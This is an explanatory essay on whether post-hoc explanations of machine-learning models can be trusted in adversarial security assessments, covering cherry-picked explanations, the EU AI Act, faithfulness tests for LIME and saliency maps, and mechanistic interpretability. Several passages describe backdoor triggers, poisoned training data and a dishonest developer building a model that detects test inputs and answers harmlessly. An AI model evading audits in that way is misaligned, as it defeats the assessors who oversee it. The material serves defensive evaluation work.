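BSI's white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (January 2025) concerns post-hoc explanations. BSI considers them useful for discovering knowledge in research and improving models in industry, but finds that their limitations make secure and reliable use questionable in assessment procedures and in technical support for consumer protection. The paper is partly meant to alert experts on the committees working out how to implement the EU's AI Act. Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a summary by a German industry network, lists disagreement between methods and susceptibility to manipulation among the challenges. A dishonest party can manipulate explanations so that they look reasonable but hide what the model does.

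The white paper casts doubt on the most widely used tools for fully understanding a system's decisions, but it doesn't contradict BSI's objective of reaching that understanding. It covers only one family of methods, so it doesn't show that nobody can assess an unexplained model.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial situations. A company that builds software for detecting skin cancer wants the system to work, as do the doctors who use it, so the company has good reason to provide helpful explanations. But a bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it benefits from an explanation that is hard to contest.

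They argue that an explanation can build trust, help someone challenge a decision or help them do better next time only if it is true. But there is generally no unique true reason for a complicated model's decision, for much the same reason that attributions are not unique. The provider can therefore choose a convenient explanation from many plausible ones, and the recipient cannot show that the choice was wrong. In a long relationship between people, an expert has an incentive to be honest because being caught giving false explanations damages their credibility, but a bank has no such incentive in a single exchange.

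Bordt and colleagues use the German Credit dataset, which describes loan applicants by 20 features, to illustrate how much choice a provider has in explaining a decision. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have altered the decision, such as "you would have received the loan if you had earned 10,000 euros more". For a common type of model, they found more than 100 different explanations of this kind for each applicant. In another experiment, they trained one classifier on breast cancer data to 96 per cent accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. The SHAP attributions of the two were hard to tell apart, so an examiner who saw only the attributions could hardly have known whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

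An examiner must send inputs to the model and observe the outputs even just to confirm that the provider's explanations are related to the model's decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this no longer needs the explanations and should test the decisions directly. For instance, the examiner can look for discrimination by running the model on applicants from different groups and comparing the results.

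This argument works best for average-case questions. A few thousand applications are enough to estimate approval rates for two groups, but they could easily miss a backdoor, so a security assessor has more use for hints about where to look. Bordt and colleagues allow for this, conceding that some of an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods. They care that the examiner, rather than the provider, designs and runs the tests. They also acknowledge that what an examiner can establish by querying a model is an open question.

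A security assessment can be less adversarial than a dispute over a loan. A developer who has paid for an evaluation wants the product to pass, and so has a reason to play down its weaknesses, but also wants to know about any backdoor someone else has planted. If a supplier poisoned the training data, an honest developer and the assessor both want to find out. Their explanations may still be wrong, but neither is choosing explanations to mislead the other.

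### Detecting cherry-picked explanations

A provider can mislead just by choosing which true statements to disclose. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines when such a choice counts as cherry-picking and studies whether an auditor can detect it.

Their definition needs a set of models F, a set of explanation methods A, and a rule that ranks explanations from best to worst. For an input x, the admissible explanations are all those that one of the methods produces for one of the models:

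E(x) = { A_f(x) : f in F, A in A }

An explanation is cherry-picked if a better one was available under the provider's own ranking rule. Suppose a bank ranks explanations higher when they change fewer features. For a refused applicant, one explanation changes her income and gender, and all the others change three or more features. If the bank reports one of the others to avoid mentioning gender, that explanation is cherry-picked.

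The definition refers to the rule the provider actually used, but an auditor knows only the rule the provider states. This limits what the auditor can find out, even with extensive access.

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The stated models, methods and ranking rule, with code and random seeds | Whether the explanations follow the stated procedure, but not whether the provider tried and withheld others |
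| Partial | Only some of this, for example code without the random seeds | Some inconsistencies, though random variation can hide deliberate selection |
| Explanations only | The reported explanations | Almost nothing in practice, unless they contradict a known limit on the model |

Hinns and colleagues tested full access on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of data about people's incomes. Their fictional provider generated ten candidate explanations per person and avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An audit of ten people showed that the provider had not always followed a stated rule to report the explanation closest to the original data. The same audit found no violations when the stated rule was to change as few features as possible, but an audit of 100 people found eight.

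The size of the audit therefore matters. If eight of 100 cases break the stated rule, a random sample of ten will miss all eight about 42 per cent of the time. In a large population with the same proportion of violations, an auditor needs to sample about 36 cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. These figures assume that the provider does not know in advance which cases the auditor will check.

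An auditor with partial access can't always reproduce the reported explanations exactly and has to judge them by general measures of quality. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change any feature with runs that could not change the sensitive ones, using different random seeds. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted runs changed fewer features on average, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better than the unrestricted ones. This happened because the tool stops at the first explanation that works instead of searching for the best.

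An auditor who sees only explanations and knows nothing about the models, methods or ranking rule cannot detect cherry-picking, because any explanation could be the best one under some procedure. Knowing a limit on the model can help. Suppose a bank claims to use a linear model, but its explanations imply that a high income helps women and harms men. No linear model can produce this pattern, which is the exclusive-or of the staircase light, so the bank's account must be false.

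The researchers recommend limiting the provider's freedom in advance, for example by requiring fixed random seeds and a standard procedure for each industry. A security assessor can apply this most simply by choosing the explanation method and running it independently. A supplier could truthfully explain that a stop sign "would count as a speed-limit sign if it were round and had a number on it", but leave out that the same would happen "if it had a yellow square on it", which is much more important. An independent search may also miss the yellow square, but it prevents the supplier from deliberately omitting it from the results.

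### Medicines and ciphers

Models can score well in tests by relying on irrelevant cues, according to an interview with the AI researcher Wojciech Samek published by the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme. One classifier, for example, recognised horses by a copyright mark in the photographs. This is an objection to the popular argument that good testing is enough because doctors prescribe medicines even when nobody knows exactly how they work.

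The comparison with medicines also has a weakness that matters more for security. A clinical trial measures how a medicine works on typical patients, and no opponent is looking for the one patient in a million it will harm. Medicines are therefore evidence that people can do without explanations when the average case matters, but not that they can do so when the worst case matters.

Ciphers are a stronger counterexample, because people attack them deliberately. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's internet traffic and stored data. It encrypts data in 128-bit blocks, using a secret key of at least 128 bits. Changing one bit of a block changes about half the bits of its ciphertext. Nobody can explain why a particular bit of ciphertext is 1 except by repeating the whole calculation.

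AES is also non-linear on purpose, because its security depends on it. Its only non-linear step is a substitution table with 256 entries. If that step were linear too, each bit of ciphertext would be a sum of plaintext bits and key bits. Anyone who knew one block of plaintext and its ciphertext could then write down 128 equations for the 128 key bits and solve them almost instantly.

Experts nevertheless assess AES with great confidence, for reasons that anyone can examine. The US standards institute NIST selected it in 2000 after an open competition with 15 candidates. Its designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, published every detail and explained why they had chosen each part. For example, the design has to resist differential attacks, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of texts with a known difference and looks for predictable differences between the ciphertexts. For any given change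 to the table's input, a particular change in its output occurs for at most four of the 256 possible inputs, or one in 64. The designers proved that any pattern of differences must pass through the table at least 25 times in four rounds of the cipher. If the steps behave independently, the probability that a given pattern survives is at most

(1/64)^25 = 2^(−150)

There are only 2^128 possible blocks, so an attacker cannot expect to find even one pair that follows such a pattern. AES has at least ten rounds. This argument covers every such pattern and does not require explaining any individual ciphertext.

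The argument does not prove that AES is secure, because an attacker might use a different method. Cryptographers are confident that AES can withstand other methods because people have publicly tried to break it for more than two decades. The best published key-recovery attack on full AES-128 takes about 2^126 steps, only about four times fewer than trying every key. Cryptographers also follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which requires a system to remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel recommend the same principle for defences in AI systems.

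Ciphers are therefore a counterexample to the claim in its general form. Experts can have good reasons to trust the security of a non-linear function whose individual outputs have no intuitive explanation, because they understand its design, the purpose of that design, and what the known attacks can achieve.

Trained models lack much of the evidence that supports confidence in a cipher. Daemen and Rijmen could explain their choice of substitution table for AES, but no developer can give a reason for each of a network's weights. A requirement such as "recognise stop signs" is also less precise than a cipher's security requirement, because it leaves many borderline cases open. Every failed attack on a cipher adds to the evidence of its security for its millions of users, whereas retraining a network produces a new function that may have new weaknesses. By 2020, adaptive attackers had overcome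 most published defences for neural networks.

Publishing everything about a system is also not enough to show that it is secure. In 2006, NIST recommended a cryptographic random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, whose specification contained fixed constants with no adequate account of where they came from. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that made the output predictable. Outsiders could not rule out such a backdoor by reading the constants, and NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014. An assessor who has a model's published weights is in a similar position, with millions of numbers instead of a few.

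### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for interpretable output and cybersecurity. Both apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, in credit scoring, or as safety components in certain products.

Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Bordt and colleagues concluded that a draft of this article arguably did not require explanations in the computer scientist's sense. The final version keeps the central requirement largely unchanged, so their reading probably still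 applies. Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Supplying explanations is not enough to meet these requirements, but the article does not make explanations a condition of cybersecurity, so a system does not automatically fail because its outputs are unexplained.

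These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the law came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

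The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. JTC 21, a joint technical committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for developing the standards. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk scheduled for 1 October 2026, describes the committee as still defining the standards.

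The speakers propose a protection profile, a reusable set of Common Criteria requirements, for systems that use machine learning. The profile could eventually have legal weight, because the Act also allows certain European cybersecurity certificates to support a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, and the EU already has a certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. The profile would have to specify what evidence an evaluator may accept in place of the missing link between a network's design and its weights.

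## Testing an explanation before relying on it

Assessors of trained models often receive explanations as evidence or compute their own. An explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong about the model, so an assessor should test it like any other evidence. A sensible order is to state the question the explanation has to answer, measure how faithful it is to the model, check that it is stable, and then find out whether it helps people judge the model. Subhash and colleagues suggest checking the properties that a computer can measure before running studies with people, which cost more.

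### Naming the question

The right kind of explanation depends on its use. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe an applicant whose loan a model has approved. A complete reason for the approval might need six facts, including her income, debts and employment, which together guarantee approval whatever else the application contains. A shorter explanation might give only her income and debts, if 98 per cent of applicants who match her on both are approved. The shorter explanation suits someone who wants to know what mattered most, but an assessor looking for ways the bank could be defrauded cares more about the 2 per cent who match her on both and are not approved.

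*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that some counterfactual explanations change the model's decision without revealing anything about the concepts it relies on. Adversarial examples can do this. Thousands of tiny pixel changes may switch the classification of an image from stop sign to speed-limit sign without showing which features the model uses to recognize either sign. This makes adversarial examples poor explanations, but they show that an attacker could change the decision.

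Before testing, the assessor should write down the question the explanation must answer and the largest acceptable error, because it is tempting to relax the standard afterwards. If the explanation answers another question, the assessor should ask for a different kind of explanation or test the model directly.

### How LIME explains an output

LIME is one of the most widely used explanation methods, and a good one for showing what can go wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside. It builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original near one input:

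1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of variants by removing random parts, for example by deleting words or turning patches grey.
3. Run the original model on every variant and record its outputs.
4. Give each variant a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original input.
5. Choose a small number of parts, such as ten, and fit a linear function of them to the outputs.

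The fitted function g has the smallest weighted error that the method can find:

error = the sum, over all variants z, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the original model and π(z) is the weight of the variant. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For example, a large positive coefficient for the word "refund" means that the word raised the output.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried LIME on models that were simple enough to read and that used at most ten words for any text. LIME found more than 90 per cent of the words that mattered. They also acknowledged two limits. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain this, because the colour affects every patch. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

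### A good fit with large errors

The function f = x² shows how a local surrogate can mislead. Suppose an assessor uses a straight line to explain the function's output at x = 1, fitting it to test inputs spread evenly over a window around that point. The table gives the line with the smallest average squared error for each of two windows. R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the line accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit.

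| Window | Half-width | Best line | R² | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 2x − 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 | 2x − 0.997 | 0.9993 | 0.0067 |

A line that fits well overall can still mislead an assessor. In the wide window, the line has an R² of 0.94, which most people would call a good fit, but it never rises above 3.33. If a door opens when the output exceeds 3.5, an assessor who relied on the line would conclude that no input between 0 and 2 opens the door, when every input in that range above about 1.87 does.

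R² is an average over the whole window, so it can be high even when the explanation is badly wrong at some points, and an attacker would look for those points. Here they lie at the edge of the window, but in a function of many inputs they could be anywhere. The assessor should search for the largest error, for example by starting from several inputs and repeatedly adjusting each one to increase the error. The search may still miss the largest error.

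If the largest error is too big, a narrower window can reduce it. The line for the narrow window is accurate but covers only a tenth of the range from 0 to 2, so an attacker who can choose any input in that range can pick one outside the window. Ten such lines placed end to end would cover the whole range with an error of at most 0.0067. This works well for one input, but a function of many inputs would need far too many windows, as with the grid of cells.

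### Guarantees for linear explanations

The line 2x − 0.67 is also wrong at x = 1, the input it is meant to explain, where it gives 1.33 and the function gives 1. LIME has the same problem. Koriche and colleagues applied it to small neural networks in 160 tasks, with ten inputs from each of 16 datasets, and its linear function never matched the model's output for the input being explained. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, it was off by more than 1. The two classes have the values −1 and +1, so this is more than half the distance between them, not more than the full distance as the paper states, but it is normally enough to put the input in the wrong class.

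Koriche and colleagues require an explanation to be exact at the input it explains, and to use no more than k features. They work with features that are either true or false, such as "income is at least 65,000", and measure two kinds of error:

- The fidelity error is the average squared difference between the explanation and the model over random inputs near the one in question, scaled so that mistaking one class for the other counts as 1.
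- The relevance error measures how much the model's output varies among inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to the one in question. For the loan applicant, it is the 2 per cent of matching applicants whom the model refuses.

The relevance error is the one that a reader of the explanation cares about. However, the researchers prove that finding the explanation with the smallest relevance error is so hard for neural networks that no efficient method is likely to exist. They get round this with a bound:

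relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

The number σ sets how closely the random inputs cluster around the original. Each feature changes with a probability of about 27 per cent at σ = 1 and about 12 per cent at σ = 2. With five features, the factor multiplying the fidelity error is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.9 at σ = 2. An explanation with a low fidelity error must therefore also have a fairly low relevance error.

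The fidelity error is easy to estimate by running the model on random inputs. For five features out of 100, the theory requires about 2.9 million runs for 95 per cent confidence that the estimate is at most 0.1 too low. The number is high because the guarantee covers every possible explanation at once. In the experiments, the results levelled off after 1,000 to 5,000 runs.

An assessor who has received a finished explanation can use a simpler test. If the explanation is that income and debts determined the decision, the assessor holds those two features fixed, varies the others at random and counts how often the decision changes. If it never changes in 3,000 runs, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it changes in fewer than about 0.1 per cent of such cases.

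On several datasets, LIME had a lower fidelity error than the new methods, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. On the credit approval data, LIME's relevance error was 4.3 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for the best new method. On the four datasets where the researchers varied the number of runs, the new methods did better with 100 runs than LIME did with 100,000. The comparison favours the new methods, because it uses the criterion that they, unlike LIME, were designed for.

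The guarantee also has two limits that matter for security. First, the error can still be large. On Nomao, one of the datasets, even the best explanations had a relevance error of more than 22 per cent. Second, the guarantee applies to an average over random inputs, and a backdoor with a rare trigger hardly affects that average.

If a linear explanation does not reproduce the model's output, an assessor should reject it or recompute it so that it does. If the relevance error is too high, allowing more features or using a smaller neighbourhood may help. If neither helps, a short linear explanation probably doesn't suit this output, and the assessor should look for joint effects between features.

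### Deletion tests

A deletion test checks an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest and running the model again. Removing a feature usually means resetting it to a reference value, such as grey for a pixel. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90 per cent probability of showing a stop sign. Greying out the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest attributions lowers this to 30 per cent, while greying out a random 5 per cent lowers it only to 85 per cent. The highly ranked pixels therefore appear to matter to the classifier's output.

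This test can mislead because a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. The holes themselves may have confused the classifier and lowered the probability, even if it had not relied on what they covered. LIME also runs the model on images with grey patches, so its explanations may pass a deletion test partly because LIME and the test use the same kind of artificial input. A dishonest developer could build a model that recognises such inputs and gives harmless outputs for them.

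Deletion tests can also miss features that can substitute for each other. If an alarm sounds when either of two smoke detectors goes off, and both have gone off, removing one signal changes nothing, so neither detector would seem to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared LIME with a method that removes one feature at a time. That method did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single feature often didn't change the prediction.

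After a failed deletion test, the assessor should repeat it with groups of features and with more realistic replacements, such as patches from other photographs. If the top-ranked features still matter no more than random ones, the explanation is not faithful enough to use. If the result depends on the replacement, the test is inconclusive, and it is better to try changes an attacker could make in practice, such as putting stickers on the sign.

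### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that needs no judgement about which features are important. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed its heat maps. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a heat map that reflects what it learned should change a great deal.

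Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals, gave almost the same picture for a trained network and a random one. Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last layer of image features. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, produced pictures similar to some of the heat maps, so a heat map can look convincing just because it outlines the object in the photograph.

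Judging the maps by eye proved unreliable. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several parts of the network. But the signs of the attributions were now unrelated to the original ones, so the map no longer showed which pixels counted for the label and which against it. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, and an analyst could easily have mistaken some of the resulting maps for real explanations. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), which reviews these experiments, only two of the methods fully passed both tests.

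Later work questioned how much failing the test proves. If a photograph contains only a bird, a faithful map and a simple outline will both highlight the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained different networks to recognise each. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps focused on whichever object determined the label. The paper still accepts that nobody should use a method whose results do not depend on the model.

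*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to a new image classifier and compared the maps using two measures of similarity. The maps were more similar on one measure than on the other, so an assessor should choose the measure in advance, preferably one that takes the signs of the attributions into account. Passing the test proves only that the explanation depends on the weights, and an attribution with all its signs reversed would also pass.

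If a method fails, the assessor should repeat the test on images with several objects. If the maps still don't change, the method is unsuitable for any question about what this model has learned.

### Planted flaws

Researchers can test whether an explanation method reveals flaws by trying it on a model with a known flaw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on data with a planted signal. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

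They then checked that the flaw was there by adding the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. A model counted as flawed if more than 85 per cent of these images moved to the planted class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did for any of the signals. Without this check, a method could seem to have missed a flaw that the model didn't have.

When an image contained the tag or the stripes, attributions and concept activation could both show that a flawed model relied on them. Concept activation measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user defines. Both methods were less effective for the blurred background. On images without the signal, none of the methods could be used to reliably distinguish a flawed model from a normal one. Attributions also gave false positives, highlighting the signal in models that ignored it.

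Backdoors resemble the hardest of these cases. An assessor who does not know about the yellow square will examine photographs of ordinary stop signs, and a heat map cannot highlight the square because those photographs do not contain it.

*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes another test for false alarms. It adds irrelevant details to the test data, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every image of one class, or the word "peach" in nearly all the sentences of one class. An explanation that gives these details much importance is presumably wrong. But a model can react to a pixel even if it never learned to, so an assessor should first check whether adding the pixel changes the model's output.

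If a method misses planted flaws, the assessor cannot treat a clean result from it as evidence that a model has no such flaws. If it raises false alarms, its findings are suspicions that need a direct test. *UNMASK* (2026) includes such a test for text classifiers. It selects texts that contain the suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with that cue, then checks whether the model chooses the associated label more often than it does for texts without the cue.

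For example, an assessor may suspect that an email filter treats the word "invoice" as a sign of a harmless message. Suppose the filter passes 15 per cent of malicious emails that contain the word (30 of 200) and 5 per cent of those that do not (50 of 1,000). The difference is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The emails with "invoice" could still be harder to detect for some other reason. To check, the assessor can add the word to malicious emails that the filter has blocked, as an attacker would, and see how many get through.

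### Stability

Subhash and colleagues define robustness, or stability, as how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Robustness matters because people tend to assume that an explanation for one input also applies to similar ones. If the explanation is unstable, an attacker may be able to produce a more reassuring one by making an invisible change to the input.

An assessor can start by generating the explanation again for the same input, using more random samples if it changes. They can then vary settings such as the size of LIME's neighbourhood. If this changes the explanation, the assessor should rely only on conclusions that hold for all reasonable settings.

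If a small change to the input produces a very different explanation, either the method or the model could be responsible. Koriche and colleagues cite earlier evidence that methods like LIME can give very different explanations for inputs that mean the same thing to a person. But the slope of the ten-fold tent map changes sign at each peak, so a faithful explanation has to change there. A method that reported the same slope on both sides would be wrong, even though its explanations were stable. The assessor can tell whether the method or the model is responsible by changing the features directly at both inputs and comparing the model's responses. If the responses are similar, the method is at fault. If they differ, the model is sensitive there, and that belongs in the security finding.

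The assessor should also test the explanation method separately on different groups of inputs, because it can be faithful for most inputs and poor for a few. For security, the most important groups are the inputs an attacker can control and those close to the boundary between two decisions.

### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can pass all these tests and still fail to help the person reading it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Everyone used models that made the same predictions, but the models varied in how many features they had and whether participants could see how they worked. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its outputs, but no better at following the model when this would have helped them. Seeing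 how the model worked also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

This result is a warning for security reviews, whose main purpose is to notice serious mistakes. It also shows that predicting a model's output and catching its errors are different abilities, so an assessor should test for the one the task requires.

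Explanations can also increase trust without making a model more accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues mention earlier research in which explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations. In one of their examples, an image classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They argue that this explanation increases trust in the classifier because the mistake is reasonable. That may be fair for sorting holiday photographs, but an attacker can still exploit a reasonable mistake.

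Ribeiro and colleagues also had more encouraging results. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using only 20 photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

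The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same photographs a second time. The flaw was also easy to see once LIME had highlighted the snow.

In a harder test, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants were warned that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. The study compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition that showed only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the flaw. Among those who were warned, only concept activation helped, and only when the signal was visible.

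The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a more recent design that makes it easier to tell what an explanation contributes. Participants first learn about a model with explanations, without explanations, or with a map of visually striking areas that contains no information about the model. This map controls for the possibility that people do better simply because they look more carefully at a picture with coloured areas. Participants then take a test without any explanations, which prevents a heat map from showing them the answer. One of the three experiments again uses a biased husky and wolf classifier.

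An assessor can run a smaller trial of this kind with the people who will review the system. The trial should include models with and without planted flaws, and the assessor should count the flaws reviewers find and the false alarms they raise. Reviewers' confidence is not a good measure of whether the explanations help. If they find no more flaws with the explanations than without them, a shorter explanation may work better. If that fails too, the assessor should leave the explanations out of the case for the system's security and give the reviewers the results of direct tests on the model.

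## Inspecting the inside of the model

An assessor who has a model's weights can try to work out how the model computes its outputs, as well as testing explanations from the outside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have done this almost completely for a few very small networks, but only partially for large language models. Their partial accounts have helped auditors find hidden problems, but auditors cannot use them to show that a model has none.

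### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113. Their main network had one layer and more than 200,000 weights, over three times as many as LeNet-5. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised those pairs, and it added the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

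The researchers then worked out its method, which is to place the numbers on a circle and add their angles. On a clock with 12 hours, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 has an angle A of 300 degrees and 3 has an angle B of 90 degrees. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two rules from school trigonometry:

- cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
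- sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

This cosine and sine belong to an angle of 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The network scores each candidate answer c, with angle C, by cos(A + B − C). The right answer, 1, gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1. The computation is non-linear because it multiplies values from one input by values from the other.

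With all 113 numbers in order on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is almost as high. The network widens this gap by using five circles with the numbers in different orders. Consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer's scores add up to 5 and the next number's to about −2.

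This account explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by removing parts of those outputs. Removing any one of the five components made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent. These tests are stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because a formula can match the outputs of a network that works in some other way.

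Here, reading the internals overcomes the problem of length, because a half-page explanation can replace a list of 200,000 weights. However, nobody needs the explanation to check this network, because a computer can quickly try all 12,769 sums. Nanda and colleagues also say that the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

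### A dispute about the algorithm

Similar networks may solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition that wraps round at 59. In some networks, they kept the attention mechanism constant. This is the part of a transformer that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. These networks appeared to take the point halfway between the two numbers on a circle instead of adding their angles.

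On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. The midpoint between 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies opposite, at 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. Zhong and colleagues call this the "pizza" algorithm, because the lines divide the disc into slices, and they call the method of adding angles the "clock".

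The pizza algorithm has difficulty with pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the clock. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause more errors. A pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, while the clock network reached 100 per cent with three. This is useful in a security assessment, because anyone who knows that a network works with midpoints can test nearly opposite pairs first.

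Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published, and analysed all the units belonging to one circle together instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm, and that the clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it does not occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how even simpler networks, with two layers, learn the task.

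Nearly three years after the first detailed account, specialists still disagreed about what some of the best-studied small networks compute. This fits the finding by Méloux and colleagues that several circuits can explain one network equally well. But an assessor can still use results that don't depend on how many algorithms there are. For example, Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza network's score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers, and that the clock network's score depended on it much less.

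### Sparse autoencoders

In a language model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to unpack them. Researchers choose a place inside the language model where its state, for one word or word fragment, is a list x of perhaps several thousand numbers. The autoencoder then works in two steps:

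1. It converts x into strengths a₁, a₂ and so on for a much larger number of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given word.
2. It rebuilds the original list by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength: x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily. With a larger λ, fewer features are active and the result is easier to read, but more of the original state is lost. In the earlier example of five concepts packed into two units, a perfect autoencoder would find five features, one per concept.

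Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "AI regulation". The labels can be wrong even if the reconstruction is good. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) thought from sample texts that one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could check every case in arithmetic, which is far harder to do for features that stand for something like refusing a request.

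### Circuit tracing

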